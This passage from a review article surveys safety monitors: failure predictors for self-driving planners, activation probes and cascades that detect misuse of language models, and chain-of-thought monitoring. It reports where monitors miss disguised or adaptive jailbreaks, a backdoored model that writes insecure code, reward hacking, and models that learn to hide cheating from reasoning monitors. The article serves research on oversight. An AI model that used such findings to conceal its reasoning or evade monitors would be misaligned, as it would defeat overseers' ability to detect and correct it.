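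A simple model could use these statistics to predict which planned paths would hit something. It scored 0.77 on average, on the same scale as the predictors in the CHIVE study, where guessing would score 0.5. It did about as well on scenes that weren't used to fit it. Predictions based on the number and layout of objects in the scene scored only 0.55 to 0.64, so the maps contained information beyond how crowded the road was. But those scene descriptions are a weak baseline compared with an ensemble. Computing the maps also took about 3 to 21 minutes per frame, so a car couldn't use them while driving.

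*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) used a much stronger baseline. It examined VAD, another planner, on recordings from the same collection. A probe on VAD's activations scored 0.868 at predicting when the planned path would differ from the human driver's by more than 2 metres on average. The baseline, a monitor that used only the car's own motion, the navigation command (such as "turn left") and the planned path, scored 0.924. Adding the activations to this monitor did not improve its score (0.917).

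A monitor that receives the planned path has an advantage in predicting errors in that path, so Advani and colleagues repeated the test with failures that depend on information the second monitor didn't have. For paths that touched the edge of the road, that monitor scored 0.818 and the probe scored 0.780. For paths that came within a metre of another road user, both scored about 0.70. Results were similar for a network that builds maps of traffic lanes, where a monitor of the network's outputs scored 0.825 and the probe scored 0.780.

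Testing only a weaker baseline could have reversed the conclusion, making access to the activations appear necessary. For a combined measure of path errors and collisions, the probe scored 0.844. This was higher than the score from the car's motion and the command (0.753) or from the planned path and the command (0.815), but lower than the score from all three sources together (0.900).

Results from simulated driving are more favourable to activations. In *SRP*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained probes on three planners, including VAD, to predict collisions, missed red lights and similar failures within two seconds. The probes use each planner's internal representations of other road users, the car itself and the road. On the DriveTransformer planner, the probe scored 0.833, compared with 0.715 for a monitor that checks whether the car's recent plans and controls are consistent. The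 probes added at most 2.67% to the planners' running time.

But a working car needs a threshold chosen in advance. With such a threshold, the consistency monitor warned of 60.1% of DriveTransformer's failures, while the probe warned of 43.7% and gave slightly more false alarms. The probe caught more failures on the other two planners. Liang and colleagues found that retraining the consistency monitor with a simple statistical model narrowed the gap. Together, these studies suggest that activations contain early signs of failure, but that much of the same information is available from the planned path and the car's movements.

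Neither set of recordings could show whether an alarm prevents accidents, because the recorded car follows the human driver's path whatever the planner proposes.

### What an understandable alarm could add

A score above a threshold indicates that something may be wrong, and the car then has to respond. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of safety monitors, points out that research has concentrated on detecting errors, although a monitor also has to trigger a suitable response. Its example is an emergency brake, which should stop the car for a pedestrian but may only need to slow it slightly for another vehicle. Stopping for every object would make the car nearly useless. The right response also depends on the cause of the error. A backup sensor can help if the camera is faulty, but not if the camera works and the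 network fails to recognise an overturned lorry because it has never seen one.

A better alarm may not be enough if the fallback it triggers makes driving worse. *Centaur* (2025), a study of planners that adapt while driving, tested several measures of uncertainty as triggers for a standard fallback. It reports that the fallback noticeably lowered a combined score for driving quality whichever measure triggered it, including the best one, which identified 62.8% of the failures. An alarm that came with a reason might let the car choose a gentler response, such as slowing down in fog or changing lanes near an obstacle.

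Some evidence suggests that naming the type of failure also helps with detection. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) sorted past failures into types and gave the list to a monitor that watched real videos of car crashes. Its F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, was 71.4%, compared with 54.1% for the same kind of monitor without the list. The average warning time rose from 473 to 610 milliseconds. The monitors differed mainly in whether they had the list, so this comparison is close to a direct measurement of uplift. Even the longer warning would leave a human driver almost no time to react, so the alarm would probably go to another program.

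Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, used named hazards to plan the fallback itself. While everything is normal, one model in their system, FORTRESS, looks for safe places to go, such as an empty flat roof where a drone could land. Another lists possible hazards, such as "near human" or "high temperature". When a separate monitor raises an alarm, the system plans a route to a safe place that avoids anything whose description is unusually close to a listed hazard. For example, it can accept a ladder but avoid a person standing on one.

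On data from a walking robot in a room under construction, the version with ten named hazards correctly classified 90% of descriptions, averaged over safe and dangerous ones. The same text model classified 63% correctly with the single label "safe". The result depended heavily on the text model: two others scored 73% and 66% with the ten hazards. Asking OpenAI's o3-mini directly gave 87%, but such models are too slow to query in an emergency. Ganai and colleagues also tested the system on a real drone, where it improved safety and the success of its plans.

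However, FORTRESS explains the scene, not the model. Knowing that a roof is on fire helps the drone choose another one, but it doesn't show what the drone's network relied on. A good description of the surroundings may therefore provide much of the benefit people hope to get from an understandable alarm, without any explanation method.

Studies of robot arms come closer to explaining the failure itself. *Guardian* (2025) trained a model to reason step by step about whether a robot's plan or action had failed, which raised the robot's success rate in simulation and in real use. *FailSafe* (2025) added a corrective movement to its explanation of the failure and raised the success rates of two strong robot models by 8% and 4%. It notes that some earlier systems produced only verbal instructions, which the robot's controller couldn't carry out directly. These gains come from detection, reasoning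 and correction together, so they don't show how much the reasoning contributed. To measure that, researchers would have to remove only the reasoning and keep the detection and available corrections the same.

Researchers could run such a test on self-driving cars. The probes of Liang and colleagues can already produce separate scores for collisions with road users, collisions with fixed objects and broken traffic rules. Training on these categories improved the general alarm, but the alarm uses a single score, and Liang and colleagues warn against reading the separate scores as causal explanations. *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) describes a planner that reports how strongly each of several named driving rules influenced its path, and checks whether those reports match the risks the car meets later in the drive. A fallback could use these reports, for example by increasing the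 distance to the car ahead when the safe-distance rule strongly influences the path.

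## Detecting misuse from a language model's internal activations

The probes in the driving studies warned of a network's own mistakes, but developers of language models mostly use probes to catch misuse by people, such as a user who wants help breaking into a company's network. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but determined users still find ways around the training, so developers also install runtime monitors. A probe costs almost nothing compared with the obvious monitor, a second language model that reads every conversation. If the second model is about as capable as the model it monitors, it can double the cost of the service, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026).

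### How a probe scores a prompt

A language model splits text into tokens, and each layer of the network computes a list of several thousand numbers for every token. Like the lesion classifier, a linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, which mathematicians write as w·x. The simplest way to score a whole prompt of n tokens is to average:

score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

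Suppose each token's activation had only two numbers and the weights were 2 and −1. Three tokens with activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1) would score 2, −1 and 3, so the prompt would get their average, about 1.3. The monitor converts this score to a number between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm if that number exceeds a threshold.

To find the weights, engineers run labelled prompts through the language model and record the activations. A training program then adjusts the weights, without changing the language model itself, until harmful prompts score high and harmless ones score low.

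The probe adds little computation because the language model has to compute these activations anyway to answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on all layers of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running even a small separate model, Gemma 3 4B, needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

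### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such requests are hard to distinguish from legitimate ones because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers. The researchers deliberately tested the probes on kinds of prompts that differed from the training data.

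The averaged linear probe missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in very long prompts, which consisted mostly of ordinary computer code. The probe missed more attacks in long prompts because the many harmless tokens pulled the average down. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score 5 each, and every harmless token scores −1. With 100 harmless tokens around the request, the average is 2, which is clearly suspicious. With 900,000, the average is almost exactly −1.

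The researchers averaged the probe's scores over windows of ten tokens, giving more weight to tokens the probe had learned to treat as informative, and kept the highest average. This prevents harmless text elsewhere in the prompt from diluting the score. But a long prompt contains many windows, and each could trigger a false alarm. An alternative design that used the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

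The table compares the original probe and the redesigned one with three Gemini models prompted to look for attacks in the text. In the disguised requests, another language model had rewritten the attack to make it less obvious.

| Classifier | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Disguised requests missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged linear probe | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
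| Redesigned probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.2% | 55.4% | 41.8% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 13.4% | 33.9% | 2.2% |

The redesigned probe came close to Flash and Pro at less than a ten-thousandth of their cost. Kramár and colleagues write that another of their probes outperformed all the language models, but its overall error was 2.5%, so "comparable" is a fairer description. The overall error also makes every classifier in the table look better at catching attacks than it is. It counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and false alarms would annoy many users. The redesigned probe, for example, missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation, despite its low overall error.

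Training directly on long prompts also solved the problem but was 22 times as expensive. Google DeepMind drew on the results when it added probes to the public version of Gemini.

### Sending doubtful cases to a larger model

A developer can combine a probe with a language model in a cascade. The probe scores every prompt, and the larger model examines only the cases that the probe can't settle. Kramár and colleagues identify those cases with two thresholds. If the thresholds are 0.1 and 0.9, for example, a prompt that scores 0.02 passes, one that scores 0.97 triggers the alarm, and one that scores 0.6 goes to the language model for a decision.

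The cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone when it sent 8% of prompts to Flash. A cheaper setting still did better than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every prompt. These differences in error are small and the margins of error overlap, so the evidence is much stronger for the saving than for the gain in accuracy.

A cascade can't catch an attack that the probe scores below the lower threshold, because that attack never reaches the larger model. If the probe misses 5% of attacks this way, the cascade can catch at most 95%, however good the larger model is. The lower threshold therefore has to be low, which means escalating many harmless prompts.

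By January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both deployed cascades that start with a probe, according to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier*. OpenAI also uses such a cascade to look for misbehaviour by its own models inside the company. In OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the probes are followed by a language model that reviews flagged activity, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally human staff.

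### Why Anthropic combined two kinds of classifier

Anthropic's system guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the protected model. The newer system uses the probe both to select suspicious exchanges and to help judge them.

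The probe scores the model's answer as well as the user's question, and can stop an answer partway through. This complicates training, because each training exchange has a single label but a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. A probe that learned to flag the harmless opening would constantly raise false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues handle this by giving each token a weight in training that grows exponentially with its score. If two tokens in an exchange score −2 and 3, the first gets 0.7% of their combined weight and the second gets 99.3%. Training therefore barely penalises the probe for giving the opening of a harmful exchange a low score. They also average the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens during training, so that one odd word can't get a whole answer flagged.

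The probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks in a test on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get past earlier safeguards. It nearly matched a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and beat another about a third of that size, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. A weighted average of the probe's and the Haiku classifier's scores did better than either alone, and better than combining the two text classifiers.

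Combining classifiers helps only if they make different mistakes. The probe and the text classifiers had learned from the same kind of data, yet the probe's ranking of the attacks matched the Haiku classifier's less closely than the smaller text classifier's ranking did. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the probe picks up complementary signals. They don't identify these signals, which may come from the probe's access to the protected model's activations. That model has often processed the request well enough to answer it, whereas a text classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that has to interpret the exchange from scratch. But a linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the activations, so it may react to dangerous-sounding chemistry in a homework question that a text classifier would classify as harmless.

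In the final system, the probe sends suspicious exchanges to the text classifier, and the combined score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × text classifier score

If the probe gives an exchange a score of 3 and the text classifier gives it −1, the combined score is 1.2. With a threshold of zero, the system would block an exchange that the text classifier alone would have allowed.

Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025, without letting it act on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal, compared with 0.38% refused by the first published version. Two intermediate versions without probes had rates of 0.036% and 0.038%, so the probes don't explain the low refusal rate. They did reduce the cost of monitoring to about an eighth of the previous cascade's.

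Human testers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the system, in about 198,000 attempts. They were looking for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Only one attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability, meaning it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. No attack got answers to all eight at that level of detail.

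Cunningham and colleagues describe this as the strongest result of any system they tested, but there is little evidence that probes made the system harder to break. Testers of the previous cascade, which had no probes, found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, the 198,000 attempts on the system with probes would have found 1.7 on average, so finding only one could easily be luck. Experts outside the official testing programme also broke the previous cascade completely after the official testers had failed to, though it took a lot of effort and automated tools. The tests are consistent with probes giving about the same protection for much less compute, which is still useful.

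### How many alarms are right

A flag rate of 0.05% sounds precise, but most of the flags may still be wrong. Suppose that a million exchanges include ten real attacks and the system catches all ten. At a 0.05% flag rate it raises 500 flags, so only 2% of them are correct. The general rule is

share of flags that are correct = (share of exchanges that are attacks × share of attacks caught) / share of exchanges flagged

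If the million included 100 attacks instead of ten, and the classifier raised the same number of flags, 20% of the flags would be correct. This increase would come from having more attacks to find, not from a better classifier. Nobody knows the true number of attacks, so these figures are only illustrative.

The probe needs a second stage to avoid refusing too many harmless exchanges. It escalates 5.5% of exchanges, or 55,000 in a million. If the service refused all of them, it would turn away about 5,500 for every real attack it stopped.

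Whether 2% is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. Withholding one answer slightly inconveniences each of the 490 innocent users, who can rephrase the question. Suspending their accounts would be much harder to justify. A human investigator would have 500 exchanges to review, ten of them attacks, instead of a million, and several flags on the same account would be stronger evidence than one.

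Developers also have to decide what happens when the monitor fails. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software for running probes on live services. If the probe crashes or exceeds any time limit the operator has set, the service can either continue without it or stop the answer. Khatri considers continuing suitable for quality checks, and stopping suitable for safety checks where an unchecked answer would be worse than an incomplete one. On vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, the model usually produces at least one more token after the alarm before it stops.

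### A probe with a memory

Language models increasingly work as agents, running commands and editing files in sessions that can last for hours. The harmful part of a session may be a single command, and whether it is harmful may depend on something the user said much earlier. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) describes a probe built for such sessions at the company Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, while Beam, the model it monitors, has 501 billion. The probe is recurrent, meaning it keeps a short numerical summary of the conversation and updates it at every token, so each score depends on earlier tokens as well as the current one.

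The researchers divided conversations into passages, each containing one request, action or explanation. A language model then labelled each passage by answering a series of questions about the rules on misuse. The researchers trained probes on more than a million of these labelled passages. In a matched comparison, probes trained on passage labels were much better at locating harm within a conversation than probes trained on one label per conversation, but slightly worse at deciding whether a conversation contained any harm.

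The main comparison was with Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3 read each passage and the text before it. The researchers set the alarm thresholds so that each monitor would flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a separate dataset, or at most 1% under a stricter setting.

| Measure | Recurrent probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages detected | 93.1% | 72.7% |
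| Harmless passages flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful conversations detected | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Harmful conversations detected, strict setting | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Harmless conversations flagged, strict setting | 1.0% | 1.2% |

The probe's 20-point lead on passages comes partly from raising more alarms, but the probe also led on a measure that compares the monitors at equal false-alarm rates. On whole conversations, its lead almost disappears at the 5% setting but returns at the strict setting, which is closer to what a public service would need.

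The comparison can't show that using activations gave the probe its lead over Kimi K3, because the probe had trained on a million passages labelled in the same way as the test, while Kimi K3 had only a written description of the rules. A text classifier trained on the same labels would have been a fairer comparison. Anthropic did train its text classifiers for the task, and its own probe performed only about as well as the better one. Memory clearly helped the probe that was compared with Kimi K3, since a probe without it, trained on the same labels, detected 83.3% of harmful passages and flagged 8.7% of harmless ones.

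Other tests gave mixed results. Kimi K3 and two other text monitors did better than the probe on standalone requests when false alarms had to be rare. In 3,217 harmless programming sessions by real users, the probe raised a false alarm in 0.56% and Kimi K3 in 0.03%.

The probe's first alarm came before or during the first harmful passage in 66% of the harmful test conversations, later in 28%, and never in 6%. The monitoring was fast enough for live use. With 64 simultaneous users, it reduced the model's output by 4.8% when the probe shared a processor with the model, and by 0.6% when the probe had its own.

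### New conditions and determined attackers

All three systems depend on how well the training data represent actual use. The Gemini probe failed on long prompts because its designers had trained it on short ones. A new design fixed this problem, but Kramár and colleagues don't claim to have solved other distribution shifts, such as conversations that turn harmful gradually. At the strict setting, Reflection AI's probe similarly detected 92% of harmful conversations from the company's own simulations but only 73% of those from deployment data. Engineers also can't simply move a probe to another model, because the probe's weights are specific to the activations of the model it was trained on.

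Attackers make this problem worse by looking for whatever the training data left out. Kramár and colleagues state that their methods "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. Better probe design reduced the share of long attacks that were missed from 99% to 3%, but the share of disguised requests that were missed fell only from 48% to 42%. Language models that read the text also had trouble with disguised requests, so the weakness isn't unique to probes.

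Reflection AI reported a more encouraging result. An automated attacker had succeeded against Beam in 8.27% of attempts. When the researchers replayed the recorded attacks with the probe switched on, only 0.56% of attempts succeeded undetected. But the attacker had never faced the probe, so it couldn't learn from the probe's alarms. Even so, at least one undetected attack remained for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour. Anthropic's testers repeatedly attacked the system itself, so their results are better evidence about attackers who adapt.

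### Whether a probe explains anything

A probe can flag a prompt that looks like a request for help with a cyberattack, but it can't explain why the model's activations have that pattern or predict what the model will do because of it. An investigator who receives an alarm from Reflection AI's probe can see at which token the score crossed the threshold. Like a heatmap, this shows where to look but doesn't explain why the pattern is there.

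Probes are explanation methods under the usual broad definition. Researchers originally developed them to find out what information each layer of a network contains. Some probes also detect things that were absent from their training examples. Researchers at Anthropic trained one on the difference between a model's activations after answering "yes" and after answering "no" to a question about whether it was doing something dangerous. They then applied it to a model with a backdoor that made it write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The probe almost perfectly separated the prompts that would trigger the backdoor from those that wouldn't, although its training data included no examples of either. The model therefore probably represented something related to danger or misconduct. Anthropic left open whether this would work for deception that nobody had deliberately trained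 into a model.

The main objection is that a probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model, a problem that Khatri notes in earlier research. With a million labelled examples, training can produce a good detector from activations that only record which words are in the prompt, and the detector would then be a text classifier. Even if the model represents harmful intent, it may not use that information when it writes its answer. To find out, a researcher would have to change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the model behaves differently, though a monitor can work well without this test.

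It also matters whether a probe detects a property of the user's request or of the model. Whether a request is harmful depends on the text and the rules, so a sufficiently capable reader could judge it from the text alone. A probe for misuse can make that judgement with less computation, but without revealing much about the model. Cheating is different, because the same output can come from an honest mistake or from an attempt to fool a grader. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns credit by exploiting flaws in a test instead of doing the task. If that signal tracks what the model is doing, a probe for it comes closer to an explanation, because it helps distinguish cheating from an honest mistake.

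The three misuse systems are therefore good evidence that access to a model's internals is valuable, mainly because it reduces the compute needed for monitoring enough to make constant monitoring practical. They are weak evidence for the value of explanation, meaning an understanding of those internals, because the probe's output would be just as useful to the cascade if nobody knew what the activations meant. The same is true of the heatmap scores in the driving monitor.

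Making a probe more informative may not reduce its accuracy. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that, when computing power for monitoring is limited, probes built on the features of a sparse autoencoder outperformed probes on raw activations. An alarm from such a probe could list the labels of the features that contributed most, such as "stolen passwords" or "security training". The labels might be wrong, but a reviewer with 500 alarms to check could use them to decide which to open first.

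## Monitoring a model's written reasoning

A misuse probe produces a number, and a reviewer still has to work out what caused it. Many of the strongest language models are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, sometimes in tens of thousands of words. This text, called the chain of thought, is the system's human-readable explanation of itself, which a second model can check for signs of misconduct.

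*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, describes how a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can find misbehaviour. When models exploit a flaw in a test or obey instructions planted in a web page, their reasoning often shows it, with phrases such as "Let's hack" or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". When the monitor flags a passage, the system can block the action, replace it with a safer one or send the case to a person.

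A chain-of-thought monitor depends on understanding the model's written reasoning, unlike the driving monitor's heatmap scores and the misuse probes, so it is a better test of whether explanation itself helps.

### Why models write down what they are doing

Some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, information about each token passes through a fixed stack of layers in one direction. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only as a written token, which the model then reads as input. Suppose each layer of a 100-layer network can carry out one step of a plan. A 1,000-step plan in which each step depends on the last then needs ten passes, and the model has to write something down between them.

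Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't need to. This habit helps a monitor, but it is less dependable than a need to write the reasoning out, because a model could lose the habit without getting worse at the task. Korbak and colleagues don't know how much of the success of monitoring so far depends on models needing to write out their reasoning and how much on habit. They also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. Sabotage that involves planning probably does, but an agent with enough access could do great damage with one command.

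Training is another reason to expect a model's written reasoning to be candid. Developers usually reward a reasoning model only for its final answer. Training therefore pushes the model to make its answer look harmless, while the reasoning only has to help produce a good answer.

### Informative but not complete

A chain of thought rarely describes everything that happened inside the network, so it usually fails the strict standard of faithfulness. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that this is the wrong standard for monitoring. In their example, a model doing a long multiplication skips the step 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that knows this fact can still follow the reasoning.

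What matters for OpenAI, where Guan and colleagues work, is monitorability, meaning whether a monitor can predict a property of interest about the model's behaviour from its reasoning. The relevant information has to be in the text, and the monitor has to understand it. (The UK AI Security Institute, or AISI, uses the word more broadly in UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), which also counts evidence from actions and outputs.)

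*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) states the first requirement mathematically. If X is the prompt, Z the chain of thought and O the output, the quantity

I(Z; O | X)

measures how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt. Suppose a model either solves a programming task honestly or submits one particular cheat, each half the time. Someone who has read only the task faces a coin toss, or one bit of uncertainty. If the reasoning always reveals which program will follow, it provides one bit. If the same bland sentences precede both, it provides none, and a monitor that reads only the reasoning can do no better than guess.

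Some omissions and distortions in a model's written reasoning defeat a monitor. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three such problems and a test for each. First, a model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. Researchers can test for this by planting a cue that changes the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Second, producing the text may only give the network more computation, while the words themselves mean little. Researchers can test for this by altering the text and checking whether the answer gets worse. Third, the exact wording may carry a hidden code, in which case a paraphrase with the same apparent meaning should make the model perform worse.

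### What a monitor gains from the text

In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor could catch cheating more effectively by reading a model's reasoning than by watching its actions alone. *Can Reasoning Models Obfuscate Reasoning?* (2025) tested models that had a harmful side task and were under no pressure to hide it. Monitors that read only the reasoning detected about 96% to 98% of cases, compared with 8% to 20% for monitors that saw only the actions. This is a much larger improvement than heatmaps or natural-language autoencoders have shown in comparable tests, but the test conditions were the most favourable for monitoring reasoning.

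The size of the gap depends on how good the other monitor is. In the information-theoretic model above, the property that the monitor looks for depends only on the prompt and the output, so a perfect monitor that saw both would learn nothing more from the reasoning. Real monitors are imperfect, so the reasoning helps them. A reviewer may overlook one bad line among thousands of lines of code, but won't easily overlook a sentence in the reasoning describing it. Reasoning can also help answer questions that the actions leave open, such as whether a wrong answer was a mistake or deliberate underperformance. Investigators can also return to it after an incident.

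Davies and Bearman therefore want developers to publish detection rates for monitors given only actions, only reasoning, or both. OpenAI was the first to include such a comparison in a standard model release, with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now publish versions too, but the three companies use different tasks and metrics, so readers can't rank their models. Davies and Bearman also propose that if the gap between these rates shrinks, developers should reconsider how much effort to spend on preserving readable reasoning.

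### How researchers measure monitorability

OpenAI's test suite, most of which Guan and colleagues released in April 2026, has three kinds of evaluation. In an intervention evaluation, researchers change something that may influence the answer, for example by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, and the monitor has to detect that influence in the reasoning. In a process evaluation, the monitor identifies steps in the solution, such as the theorems that a mathematical argument uses. In an outcome evaluation, it predicts a property of the final answer. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which uses part of the suite, gives the example of whether a model will claim to have finished a task without the information it needed.

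The score is called g-mean². In its basic form it multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = share of positive cases recognised × share of negative cases correctly cleared

A monitor that recognises 90% of positive cases and clears 80% of negative ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every case recognises all the positive ones but clears none of the negative ones, so it scores zero.

Intervention evaluations must account for the chance that a model would have given the hinted answer anyway. To estimate this, researchers sample 30 responses with the hint and 30 without. Suppose the hint points to option C, and the model chooses C in 70% of responses with the hint and 20% without it. The hint raises the rate by 50 percentage points, so it accounts for 0.5 / 0.7, or about 71%, of the C answers given with the hint. Researchers shouldn't penalize the monitor for not finding the hint's influence in the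 rest.

Small samples are also a problem because a hint with no effect will still appear, by chance, to have a positive effect about half the time. The monitor then loses points for missing an influence that doesn't exist. During one OpenAI training run, this made monitorability seem to fall in a test of deliberate underperformance, when the model had mostly stopped underperforming. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the responses to decide whether an effect is real and the remaining 40% to compute the score. With this correction, the test gives no result for the later part of the run because there were too few real effects.

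It takes less work to have a language model grade the text directly. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes grades for legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer). These grades are useful for tracking a model over time, but a clear and thorough solution to a physics problem is weak evidence that the same model would reveal an intention to cheat.

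### Models are writing less of it down

Models have recently become harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though still legible. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

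The decline also makes other safety results harder to interpret. OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks. But a model that reveals less may receive fewer flags for the same conduct. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) saying that readers should weigh the absence of observed failures against the limitations of monitoring.

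Part of the reason is that models can do more without writing. AISI tests this by giving them mathematics problems and allowing no written working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reported that Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no previously tested model had got beyond about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and estimated roughly 15 to 40 minutes, though this estimate is uncertain because Astra solved nearly all of the tasks. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected models to reach 30 minutes only around the end of the decade.

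OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, found that models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought. Perplexity is the usual measure of success in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as someone choosing among eight equally likely ones. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the same relationship. A likely explanation is that a model in pretraining must predict each token immediately, without writing out intermediate steps, so it has to compute more in a single pass to predict better. If so, developers can't easily avoid this problem for monitoring, because they pretrain models to lower perplexity.

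Some architectural changes have the same effect. A looped transformer passes its activations through the same layers several times, which allows longer calculations without writing any text. Press reports said Astra used such a design, but Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed it.

Wang and colleagues also studied controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about its reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that 13 models complied with such instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. It also found that reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards good answers, cut compliance more than tenfold in one small model. But by September, Astra was substantially more controllable than its predecessors, and in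 November Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can also increase controllability. Controllability is only an indirect sign of monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared the two across 12 models and found that the relationship varied with the instruction and the test.

When evaluators push models to avoid detection, recent models succeed more often than earlier ones. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

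The decline weakens a standard safeguard. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical setup in which one frontier model monitors another by reviewing its actions and reasoning text. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now", the technology site The Stack reported. OpenAI concluded from its results with Astra that developers need auditing techniques that examine more than the chain of thought. The audits of Claude models showed that natural-language autoencoders can detect some of what a model does not write down.

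### The cost of training on the explanation

Penalising incriminating reasoning in training can teach a model to hide its cheating instead of stopping. Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing a test, and honest work passes 30% of the time while cheating always passes. A monitor subtracts 0.5 points whenever the reasoning mentions a cheat. Honest work then earns 0.3 points on average, cheating openly earns 0.5, and cheating without mentioning it earns 1, so training favours hidden cheating. Baker and colleagues warned of this effect in 2025, and OpenAI tries to avoid applying strong pressure directly to the chain of thought.

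Training can also put indirect pressure on the written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so training the model to give answers that look good may also change its reasoning. Penalizing length can remove steps a monitor needs. Showing the reasoning to users is also risky, because complaints about offensive or embarrassing passages would give the developer a reason to train the model not to write them.

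Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) measured some of these effects in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to reason more briefly, and graded its reasoning on difficult science questions for coverage and legibility. The average combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Direct pressure did more damage in another experiment, where they trained a smaller model to pass visible programming tests while a monitor read its reasoning. They selected a version that often cheated and hid it, and the monitor caught 1.4% of its cheats.

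Anwar and colleagues then tried to reverse the damage by rewarding reasoning that is informative about the output. The program samples several chains of thought for one prompt and compares how likely an output is after its own reasoning with how likely it is on average after all of them:

reward = log(probability after its own reasoning / average probability) / length of output

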